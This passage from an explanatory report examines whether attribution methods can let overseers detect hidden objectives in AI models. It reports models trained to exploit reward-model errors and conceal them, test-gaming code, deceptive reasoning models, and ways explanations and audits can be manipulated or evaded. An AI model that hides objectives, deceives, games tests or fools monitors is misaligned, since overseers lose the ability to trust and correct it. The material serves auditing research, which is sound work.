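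The share of influence that starts at error nodes is more informative than the sum. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures the share of the influence on an output that traces back to the words of the prompt, with the rest starting at error nodes. The score was 0.61 for one example and 0.37 for the same prompt with a simpler kind of transcoder, although the sums balance in both graphs. (Their separate "completeness score" gives partial credit for partly explained steps and doesn't measure whether the sums are exact.) Without corrections, their best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts.

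Readers rarely see the whole graph, which can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Error nodes can also be most common where an overseer most needs an explanation. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. A rare trigger might cause the same difficulty.

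The graph also freezes the attention weights, so it doesn't explain how the model computed them. For example, a model answers "B" when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to the tokens around option B, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention weights. A later update from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, adds a way to break down attention.

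By default the graphs also leave out inactive latents. The reporting model may not report a fault because a latent for sending reports was suppressed. A researcher who suspected this could add the latent to the graph, but would have to find it among millions of inactive latents.

Finally, the corrected model may produce the right output by different steps. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original and corrected models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Still, the influence of one latent on another in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of removing the first latent from the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses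 that need testing on the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although the attributions summed to the correct total for all of them. They say that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

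### Tracing a planted objective

One of Lindsey and colleagues' cases examines a model with a planted objective, taken from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train assistants using a reward model, which imitates human ratings of answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to reveal that it does so.

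The model also started to exploit the other five errors and new ones described in a prompt. It therefore seems to have learned to do whatever it expects reward models to rate highly, not just 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues call this an objective because the behaviour is consistent with a single aim across many settings, including some that were not part of training.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder for this model and found a latent that, in ordinary text, was active almost only where the text mentioned the invented errors or the fictional study behind them. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same sentences without conversation formatting. They found several related latents, drew graphs for three of the model's odd behaviours, and suppressed the latents to see what changed.

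| Behaviour | What the graph contains | Effect of suppressing the reward-model latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself | Reward-model latents and poetry latents jointly promote the extra verse | Its probability falls from about 48% to about 12% |
| Following a list of law schools with advice to call the emergency services or to vote | Reward-model latents and law latents jointly promote the change of subject | Emergency advice falls from 42% to 6% of answers, and voting advice from 56% to 0% |
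| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Reward-model latents have a weak influence, and ordinary recipe latents a stronger one | The answer changes to "vegetables" |

These results are the best support for premise 4 so far. The model's objective appeared in the graphs as a latent that a person could recognise, and suppressing it and related latents reduced the behaviour. But the soup example also shows the problem with premise 2. The reward-model latents contributed little to the score for "chocolate", but the answer depended on them. In this case, an overseer who ignored small shares would have missed the objective and attributed the answer only to a habit of adding chocolate to recipes. The model did have that habit, because its training had rewarded chocolate directly.

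Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they had trained the transcoder on data that included the invented documents. They warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation in another model. Finding no problem, they write, would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking the model safe. Anthropic later built a replica of the model with the planted objective and found a relevant latent. It ran no blind audit, so it was unsure whether the latent would have helped auditors.

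### Four teams look for the objective

Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of the original model, in which four teams investigated it without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model tended to add verses about its own poems, and list more than 90% of the errors it exploited.

| Team | What it had | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
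|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found a latent for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Found such a latent after cataloguing odd behaviours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Got the model to mention reward models, then planned to search the data for such terms | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

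Team 1 was effectively one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active latents. One of them was also active on the invented documents, which revealed the planted objective. Team 2 took longer to find a similar latent. It collected strange behaviours, listed them in a prompt, and found that the latent was the eighth most active.

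Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers, such as the start of a private note about what the model "should remember not to mention". Some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models and the fictional study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it happened to find one of the documents by searching for a character's name. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

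None of these solutions relied on attribution. The two teams with autoencoders looked at which latents were active, not how much each contributed to an output. The three successful teams all had access to the training data, where one text in 10,000 described the invented errors.

Team 1 could have done the same work with a simpler tool. Marks and colleagues later searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, using a small separate model to measure similarity, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't have revealed that model's hidden knowledge. Team 1's latent may likewise have responded only to talk of badly behaved AI. But the latents also worked in cases where the search failed, such as a transcript in which the model simply put chocolate in a recipe. At the marker that opens the model's turn, 83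 latents were active in over 90% of ordinary conversations, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. An auditor with no particular suspicion could have found those two by inspecting all 83.

Marks and colleagues also tried a technique with the same aim as latent attribution. They took an odd answer, steered the model with each latent in turn, and measured how much more or less likely the answer became. This picked out the reward-model latents, but only when they steered strongly and ignored the sign of the effect. For some of the errors, steering towards a reward-model latent made the expected behaviour much less likely. The researchers could not explain this, and an auditor who trusted the sign would have concluded that the latent opposed the behaviour.

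### AuditBench and the gap between a tool and its user

A single model and four teams can't establish which tools work best. AuditBench allows a broader comparison, with 56 models that conceal their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. They trained four models for each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on documents describing it. One model in each pair received tougher training against confessing.

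The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The agent audited every model 16 times in each configuration.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with a helper AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
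| Letting the model write the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of AuditBench's 13 configurations included attribution. Five tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, a method that decodes intermediate activations into words, and a separate model trained to describe activations in plain language. None of them divides an output into shares. AuditBench tests whether an auditor can use readable information from inside a model, but it doesn't measure how well attribution works in an audit.

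These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the tougher training. When the models with tougher training had also learned from conversations, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own and still not help the agent. Often the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain-text continuation without the helper, the agent never tried the continuation tool. Some tools also produced false leads. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

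Accurate evidence did not always lead the agent to the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder's output included latents for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues note that an agent has to work out which of many latents matter without knowing what it is looking for. An agent given a list of exact attribution shares would still have to do this.

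The latents did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with plain chat and in eight with the autoencoder, which listed latents for regulation and AI governance. It identified the behaviour in 15 when continuing plain text with the helper.

None of the tools that used internals helped the agent audit the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. This is probably because the behaviour appears only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, and several of these tools drew their evidence from 50 general prompts. Those prompts probably didn't include such a user, so the evidence would have lacked anything that the claim activates. Letting the model write the user's messages worked much better, because the model invented users from Anthropic. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one such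 model and 14 of 16 of another.

### Locating the step towards deception

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, apply attribution to deception directly. They put four reasoning models in situations where deceiving someone would be advantageous, without telling the models to deceive. In one, the model sells a car it knows has defects. In another, it plays a card game that allows bluffing.

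To find out when a model became committed to deception, the researchers cut its reasoning off after a given sentence, let it continue 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised that proportion by more than 0.3, they called it a commitment point. Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive cases had a commitment point, depending on the model, and it usually came a little after the middle of the reasoning.

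They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the separate units of a model's attention. For each commitment point, they compared the deceptive sentence with an honest one the model had written from the same starting point. They used the gradient to estimate how much the deceptive sentence's probability would change if a head's activation were replaced with its activation from the honest one. This is a first-order estimate, like latent attribution, and the heads' estimates need not sum to any particular total.

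To check the estimates, they replaced the activations of the highest-ranked heads. They chose these heads using the card game alone, and needed between 8 and 128, at most 8.3% of a model's heads. In the four other situations, replacing them reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Replacing random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

The same heads worked in new situations, which is good evidence that the models' deceptive choices share some mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that the computation itself is deceptive, because Merrill and Srivastava label actions rather than their purpose. In one situation, the model guides someone through a maze and is paid for each instruction. Any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive, so a model that is simply bad at mazes would also count as deceptive.

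### Giving up the exact sum on purpose

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) drops exact sums and trains a ranking directly instead. Every component of the model, such as an attention head, starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method draws a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components as they are. It replaces the activations of the others with those from a contrasting prompt, then adjusts the scores to better preserve the original behaviour. After many steps, the components that matter most should have the highest scores, whatever the value of k.

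Only the order of the scores matters. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so their sum has no meaning. Arora and colleagues point out that their method therefore falls outside the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. They add that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended methods that optimise directly for the user's task. The new method is still closely related to integrated gradients. After a single training step, its scores are on average a version of integrated gradients shifted by a constant, and further training moves them away from it.

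The extra training helped. On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6 on average, and the next best entry scored 1.95. An overseer who wants to know which parts of a model matter may therefore do better without completeness. But the benchmark uses simple tasks, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, where researchers know which behaviour they want to explain. The method needs a measure of that behaviour to train on, which someone who doesn't know what a model is hiding could not supply.

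### Planted objectives and natural ones

All the audits in this section depend on planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. Marks and colleagues' model learned its objective from documents that stated the necessary facts outright, and the successful teams uncovered the objective by finding those documents. A model trained without those documents generalised much less. An objective that grew out of many small influences in ordinary training might not be traceable to any such documents, or perhaps to any single latent.

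AuditBench has a similar weakness. Its models received short, narrow training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Some of the planted behaviours are also closer to habits than to objectives, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

Planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental ones in one respect, because the researchers trained their models specifically not to confess. Marks and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic. A model that acquired an objective by accident might admit to it.

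Two of the studies come closer to natural cases. OpenAI's health model was trained only to give bad medical information, but it became more broadly misaligned without anyone designing it to. Merrill and Srivastava's models deceived because their situations rewarded it. In both studies, the researchers could confirm that a latent or a set of heads changed the behaviour, but they could not check whether they had found the model's objective because there was no planted objective to compare it with.

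## Explanations that are made to mislead

Premise 5 of the certificate argument is that nobody can remove the signs of a hidden objective from the attributions without changing the model's behaviour. For methods with implementation invariance, this is true if "behaviour" means the output for every possible input, but false if it means only the output for realistic inputs, which are all that users and most testers see. In the reporting model, for example, the formulas F × M and F⁹⁹ × M agree in all four real cases, but integrated gradients give M a far smaller share of a reported fault under the second. A developer who preferred the second explanation could switch formulas to get it without changing the model's output in any real case.

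### Why the same behaviour allows different explanations

Realistic inputs lie on a small part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. A picture with 784 pixels can vary in 784 directions, but a handwritten digit stays plausible only if it varies in a few ways, such as the slant or thickness of its strokes. Training fixes a model's outputs on realistic pictures but leaves its outputs on other inputs largely undetermined.

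Many attribution methods depend on those other outputs too. A gradient describes what happens when one pixel changes and the rest stay fixed, which rarely produces a realistic picture. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values also rely on artificial inputs. Someone can change the explanation by changing the model's response to such inputs, and testing the model's accuracy on real data will not reveal the change.

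*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) turned this observation into a theorem. It assumes that the model's gradients are bounded and that realistic inputs lie on a smooth surface, where they vary in d independent directions, far fewer than their D features. Then for any model and any target explanation, another model exists that has exactly the same outputs on that surface, and whose explanations there differ from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. Errors are scaled so that the largest possible squared error in one entry is 1.

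The bound comes from counting directions. Agreement on the data fixes the model's slope in d of the D directions, and the slope can match the target exactly in the rest. Each fixed direction adds a squared error of at most 1, so the average over all D directions is at most d/D. Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions when they estimated the data manifold for 784-pixel pictures. With those numbers, the bound would be about 0.04.

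A small bound does not mean that a manipulator can produce every target explanation. Suppose 100 features always rise and fall together by the same amount, so that d = 1 and D = 100. The data then fix the sum of the 100 gradients, and no model that agrees on the data can reverse the sign of all of them. The proof counts errors in directions along and across the data, so this complete reversal counts as an error in only one of the 100 directions. A manipulator can therefore move importance from one feature to another more easily than change the features' combined effect.

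The proof covers the gradient, the gradient times the input, and one rule for layer-wise relevance propagation in ReLU networks. It covers integrated gradients only when the data are flat and the model is a logistic regression, so for deep networks the evidence on that method is experimental. Anders and colleagues produced image classifiers whose explanations resembled a picture of the number 42, with a structural similarity of around 0.8. When they targeted integrated gradients, accuracy fell from 98.97% to 98.95% on handwritten digits, from 94.72% to 94.65% on clothing, and from 92.47% to 91.62% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The classifiers' behaviour was nearly unchanged, though a careful comparison might detect the drop on CIFAR-10.

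### Exact sums offer no protection

A complete attribution method satisfies completeness for every function it can handle, including the altered model. The new shares add up to the altered model's output minus its baseline output, so an overseer who checks the sum will find nothing wrong. If both the input and the baseline are realistic, the total is also the same as before the alteration.

Anders and colleagues simulated a lender whose classifier relied mainly on the applicant's gender. Tax was always 40% of income in their data, so they could build a second classifier that made identical decisions but whose explanations pointed to income and tax. The income and tax shares were very large and had opposite signs, so they almost cancelled. Gender's share was exactly the same as before, and it looked negligible only because the charts scaled each explanation by the combined size of its shares.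 Reading the unscaled shares would have exposed this lender, but it might not expose one whose other data reveal the applicant's gender, because then gender's own share can change too.

### Three things a manipulator can change

A manipulator can change the model, the input or the sample of baselines, and researchers have shown that each can work:

- **The model.** Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, hid classifiers' complete reliance on race or gender from SHAP and from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input.
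- **The input.** Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found that barely visible changes to a picture could give it almost any explanation under six methods, including integrated gradients, while the network's output stayed nearly constant.
- **The baseline sample.** Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, left the model untouched and cut a sensitive feature's share by up to 90% by choosing which people served as baselines.

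The last case shows how little the total constrains the shares. Laberge and colleagues imagine a company that cites privacy as a reason to give its auditor only a subset of its data. The auditor has the model's outputs for everyone and tests whether the subset's outputs look typical. To pass, the company has to keep the average output about right, which also keeps the total about right, but the shares can still change. Repeating the audit on the same subset will reproduce the misleading result.

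An overseer can prevent this by drawing the sample, and can make changed inputs less likely by choosing the inputs. A changed model is harder to rule out because the overseer usually gets the model from the party being audited.

### Defences against changed inputs

Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness to sharp bends in the network's function. They proved a limit on how much a small input change can turn the gradient, and the limit tightens as the bends become smoother. Computing the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network largely restored the original explanations, and the smoothed method was also harder to manipulate directly. It needs one forward and one backward pass, while averaging over noisy copies of the input typically takes 10 to 50 of each. However, the explanation describes the smoothed copy, so with integrated gradients the attributions would sum exactly to the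 copy's output difference, not the original network's.

Combining several attribution methods may also help, since a changed input that misleads one method may not mislead the others. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) warns that this advantage disappears if the manipulator can change the network's weights, because such changes carry over to all the methods considered in the paper.

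### Defences against changed models

#### Projection onto the data manifold

Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the data manifold. Two models that agree on the data have the same slopes in those directions, so their projected gradients are identical. In the lending example, the original and altered classifiers again had matching explanations. In the image tests, projection removed most of the manipulation, and projected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate even when the researchers targeted them directly.

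Finding the manifold for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues expected larger collections of photographs to be a challenge. The guarantee is also weaker for integrated gradients, because the points between baseline and input usually lie off the manifold, where the right projection is unknown. Anders and colleagues used the projection at the input instead, which worked in their tests but is unproven. Projection also generally breaks completeness, because it removes part of each gradient and nothing replaces the missing amount.

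#### Detection of models that treat artificial inputs differently

The models that Slack and colleagues built behave one way on real data and another way on the artificial mixtures that SHAP and LIME feed them. They resemble the reporting model, with the explanation method in the role of the monitor. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a detector for this difference in behavior. It compares the model's answer for each input with its answers for similar real inputs, and flags the model if disagreements are much more common among the artificial inputs.

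They tested it on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants and the crime rates of communities. These were the detection scores:

| Explanation method | Unmanipulated models | Manipulated models |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

A threshold can separate the two groups perfectly in both rows, but the gap for LIME is only 0.01. An overseer would also have to set the threshold before knowing which models were manipulated.

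Carmichael and Scheirer also use the detector as a filter, which removes suspicious artificial inputs before the explanation method uses them. On the loan data, manipulation reduced the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the features the model really used from 0.24 to 0.12, and the filter raised it to 0.27. (Even a perfect ranking would score low here, because the model used only one feature out of many.)

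The overseer needs a trusted set of realistic inputs, which may be hard to collect, and has to query the model many times without arousing suspicion. Carmichael and Scheirer tested only Slack and colleagues' type of manipulation and did not consider a developer who uses it irregularly.

#### Shapley values on the data manifold

Conditional Shapley values use only realistic inputs, so models that agree on the data get the same shares. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested this on a network that predicts income from census records. They trained it further to ignore the column for sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, yet the share that marginal Shapley values gave to sex fell to zero. The conditional shares remained similar.

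Frye and colleagues regard the marginal result as a failure, because the new network treats people almost as the old one did. But Janzing and colleagues' causal argument favours the marginal version. An overseer who suspects discrimination may well prefer the conditional answer, even though it can attribute part of the output to a feature that the model ignores. The conditional method also requires a second model that learns how features vary together. In the more accurate of Frye and colleagues' two versions, the overseer must train a new second model for each model under audit.

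Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, offer a compromise. Their method fills in missing features as the marginal version does, but discards any mixture that falls outside a region of realistic inputs. The shares still add up exactly, with the average output over that region as the baseline. In one test, a model used only the first of two strongly correlated features. The conditional version ranked the second, unused feature highest for more than 30% of inputs and the restricted version did so for 4%, while the marginal version never did. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model outside the realistic region. The marginal version now ranked the second feature highest for more than half of the inputs, and the restricted version did so for about 10%.

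Taufiq and colleagues altered classifiers that relied only on race, using data about defendants and communities. The restricted version ranked race first in most cases and never ranked first the irrelevant columns meant to distract from it. This test favoured the defence, because the classifiers' behaviour changed at the edge of the same region that the defence used. An overseer would have to guess where that edge lies. They also point out that a smaller region gives more protection but makes the attributions less accurate about the features' causal effects.

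#### What these defences cannot detect

Projection and conditional Shapley values resist manipulation because they don't depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data. For the same reason, they cannot reveal a trigger that the data do not contain. Conditional shares could not distinguish the honest reporting model from the dishonest one when the data contained no unmonitored faults, even though nobody had manipulated either model. An overseer looking for such a trigger has to study unusual inputs, where a manipulator also has the most freedom.

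### Are built-in explanations safer?

Some networks produce an explanation as part of their calculation, which might make the explanation harder to separate from the behaviour. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) tests this with prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with stored examples and display the closest matches as the explanation.

Researchers replaced the stored examples in three bird classifiers with pieces of car photographs. The most accurate network still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before, although its explanations now matched birds with cars. The smallest network's accuracy fell more, from 84.5% to 77.8%. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the displayed examples make sense.

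They also planted triggers in prototype networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays, and tried to keep the triggers out of the explanations. Depending on the network and the data, the triggers changed the answer in 75% to 91% of cases, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. The explanations often didn't show the trigger, though some highlighted it. Omitting a trigger that is in the picture is a worse failure than missing one that no input contains. Inspecting the stored examples didn't reveal the triggers either, because the examples came from pictures without them.

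Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a wing, and then calculate the answer from those concepts. Baniecki and Biecek expect triggers to be easier to notice in these models, because people can compare the named concepts with the picture. They did not test this, and knew of no work that had planted triggers in such models.

It is unclear how well B-cos networks would resist manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek mention them as another design with built-in explanations but did not attack them. The theorem of Anders and colleagues doesn't settle this, because B-cos shares come from the weights the network computes for each input, not from its gradient. The pressure towards alignment might limit what a manipulator can do. But the exact sum holds whatever the network has learned, so there is no reason to assume these networks are safe.

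*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) presents a method that falls between built-in explanations and ones computed afterwards. It reports that the method's explanations changed relatively little on models trained to have uninformative gradients, while those from gradient-based methods became much worse.

### Misleading developers and misleading models

In all these studies, people arranged for the explanations to mislead. None examined a model that falsified its own explanations. A developer can choose the weights, inputs and baselines, but a trained model normally controls none of them, so evidence about developers does not apply directly to models.

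Training could still produce a misleading model without anyone intending it. If developers reward clean attributions, or discard models with suspicious ones, they may end up with a model that has clean attributions but unchanged conduct. Frye and colleagues' census network is the closest evidence. A well-meaning developer trying to remove a bias might also train a network to ignore the column for sex, see its marginal share fall to zero and conclude that the bias had gone. The experiment shows that training can change a model's attributions without changing its conduct, but not that a model would seek this result to protect an objective.

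A model might also react to the audit itself. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, the manipulated models contained a small standard classifier that separated real inputs from artificial ones with a balanced accuracy of 99% for LIME and 71% to 85% for SHAP. Li and colleagues found that language models can distinguish tests from real use when asked, so they could plausibly recognise prompts with words blanked out or swapped. Self-directed deception would also require the model to answer those prompts differently in order to mislead the auditor, and neither study tested for that.

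Because language models write part of their own input, they could also hide an influence by passing it through their own text, intentionally or not, as the two-step reporting model does with its note. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental finding.

The two threats call for different precautions. An overseer who distrusts the developer needs to control the inputs and baselines, and needs proof that the explanation came from the model in use. A developer who distrusts the model can keep attributions out of training and model selection, so that neither process favours models with clean attributions.

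## What an overseer can certify

An overseer who cannot certify that a model has no hidden objective may still be able to certify a narrower claim. The table lists seven claims roughly from weakest to strongest, though a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a proof that a feature cannot change the output doesn't show which model an explanation came from.

| Claim | Access needed | Cost | What it leaves open |
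|---|---|---|---|
| The shares add up correctly | Outputs at the input and the baseline | Two runs of the model | How the total is divided |
| The explanation came from the committed model | A commitment and a proof from the developer | Up to 1.5 minutes per explanation for small models | Whether the committed model was built to mislead |
| Small changes barely affect the explanation | A limit on how steep the model is | Little, once the limit is known | Whether the explanation is misleading to begin with |
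| A feature cannot change the output within a stated region | The weights, or a run for every input in the region | Exponential in the worst case | Everything outside the region |
| A feature rarely changes the output over a stated distribution | Runs on independent cases | 6,000 runs for a limit of 0.1% | Rarer effects and other distributions |
| No trigger exists | A proof covering every possible input | Out of reach by exhaustive testing | Objectives that need no trigger |
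| No hidden objective exists | An agreed definition of an objective and a way to test for it | Unknown | Nothing, if anyone could prove it |

### Exact sums and proofs of explanation

Checking the sum can catch a programming error, or too few steps in integrated gradients. It would not catch a developer who calculated the shares on a different model, if that model gave the same outputs at the input and the baseline.

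*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) shows how to rule out such a switch while keeping the model private. In its example, a bank refuses a loan and wants to give the applicant an explanation that can't be contested. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later claim to have committed to different ones. For each applicant, the bank then returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify that the agreed method, run on the committed weights, produced the explanation, and reveals nothing else about the weights.

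The explanation method is LIME, which fits a linear model at random points around the input. A bank that chose those points could pick ones that make its decision look harmless. The bank and the applicant therefore each supply a random number, and the points depend on the sum of the two. The bank must commit to its number before it receives the applicant's. Checking that a linear model is close to the best fit takes less computation than finding the best fit, so Yadav and colleagues include only the check in the proof.

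The system was tested on small ReLU networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) with three standard datasets. When standard LIME explained the networks, each proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes long.

LIME is not complete, but a similar system could in principle cover Shapley values, which are. Shared random numbers would also stop a company from choosing a sample of baselines that made its model look good, if it had already committed to its full data. Neither measure would help against the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to behave differently on artificial inputs. A bank could commit to such a classifier and then give a valid proof that each misleading explanation came from it.

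Until recently, proofs of this kind were impractical for large language models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge checking of a language model's output as thousands of times slower than running the model. That November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary use. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve can produce proofs for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor.

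FlashProve covers a model's responses but not explanations of them. Shapley values and occlusion use only a model's outputs, though, so an overseer could calculate them from proven runs if the proofs covered scores as well as text. Removing each word of a 1,000-word prompt in turn takes 1,001 runs, including one for the full prompt. If every run had the same overhead, the explanation would take about 70,000 to 95,000 times as much computation as one ordinary run.

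An overseer who has the weights can calculate the explanation directly and doesn't need a proof of it. A commitment is still useful, because it can show that customers are getting the model the overseer tested.

### Explanations that stay stable

An overseer might also want to know that a slightly different input would not change the explanation. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves limits on how much the explanation can change for methods that remove features and observe the effect, including Shapley values, LIME and occlusion. The limits hold if the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves and always lies between −B and B.

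With a single baseline, moving the input by a distance r changes each feature's Shapley value by at most 2 × L × r. For each group S, the features outside S stay at their baseline values, so the mixed input moves by at most r and v(S) changes by at most L × r. Feature i's Shapley value is a weighted average of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and each of the two values in a difference can change by at most L × r.

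The same limit holds for marginal Shapley values. For conditional Shapley values, L + 2BM replaces L in the limit, where M measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change with the known features. M is 0 if the features are independent, but it can be very large if one feature is nearly a combination of the others.

These limits are often too loose to be useful. If a model's score lies between 0 and 1, each share against a single baseline lies between −1 and 1, so it can't change by more than 2 anyway. The limit is therefore informative only if L × r is less than 1. Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances gives a safe value for L. With ten layers that each stretch distances up to threefold, the product is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the limit is informative only for changes smaller than about 0.00002. The smallest valid L may be far lower, but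 it is hard to calculate. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard attention has no finite L over all possible inputs, so for many language models an overseer would first have to restrict the inputs.

Lin and colleagues also examine how changing the model affects v(S). If two models agree on every realistic input, and a fraction q of the mixed inputs for a group S are realistic, their values of v(S) can differ by at most 2B(1 − q). With B = 1, this bound is 0.2 when q = 0.9. When q = 0 it is 2, which is no restriction because both values lie between −1 and 1. Manipulators exploit this freedom by changing a model only on artificial inputs.

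For conditional Shapley values, q is 1, so the two models get identical shares. Lin and colleagues suggest calling this "strong" implementation invariance. A method with the "weak" form guarantees equal attributions only for models that agree on every possible input.

A dishonest model can have stable explanations. For values of F and M between 0 and 1, the dishonest reporter R = F × M satisfies the condition with L = √2 and the honest reporter R = F satisfies it with L = 1, so both could receive a certificate of stability. With a monitored baseline, their shares for a reported fault are also identical, so the dishonest model's explanation would be misleading even though it is stable.

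### Proving that a feature cannot change the output

Formal verification directly checks how a model's output depends on chosen features. The overseer states which features may vary and by how much, and a program tries to prove that the output stays the same, or within a stated range, for every input within those limits.

The one-neuron version of the reporting model, R = ReLU(F + M − 1), shows how this works. If there is no fault, F is 0. As M varies from 0 to 1, the sum inside the ReLU varies from −1 to 0, so the output is always 0. This proves that monitoring makes no difference when there is no fault. If there is a fault, F is 1 and the sum varies from 0 to 1, so the output may vary too. The program can then try M = 0, find that the report disappears, and return this case as a counterexample. It finds the trigger even if every earlier test took place under monitoring, but the overseer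 must first name M as a feature that might matter.

For larger networks, a program can pass such ranges from layer to layer, but ranges do not record which values occur together. For example, the networks A and B from the discussion of DeepLIFT always give the same output. When there is a fault and M varies from 0 to 1, each output also varies from 0 to 1. From these ranges alone, the program can only bound A − B between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The program can get a tighter bound by treating each combination of on and off ReLUs separately, since the network is linear within each one, but n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

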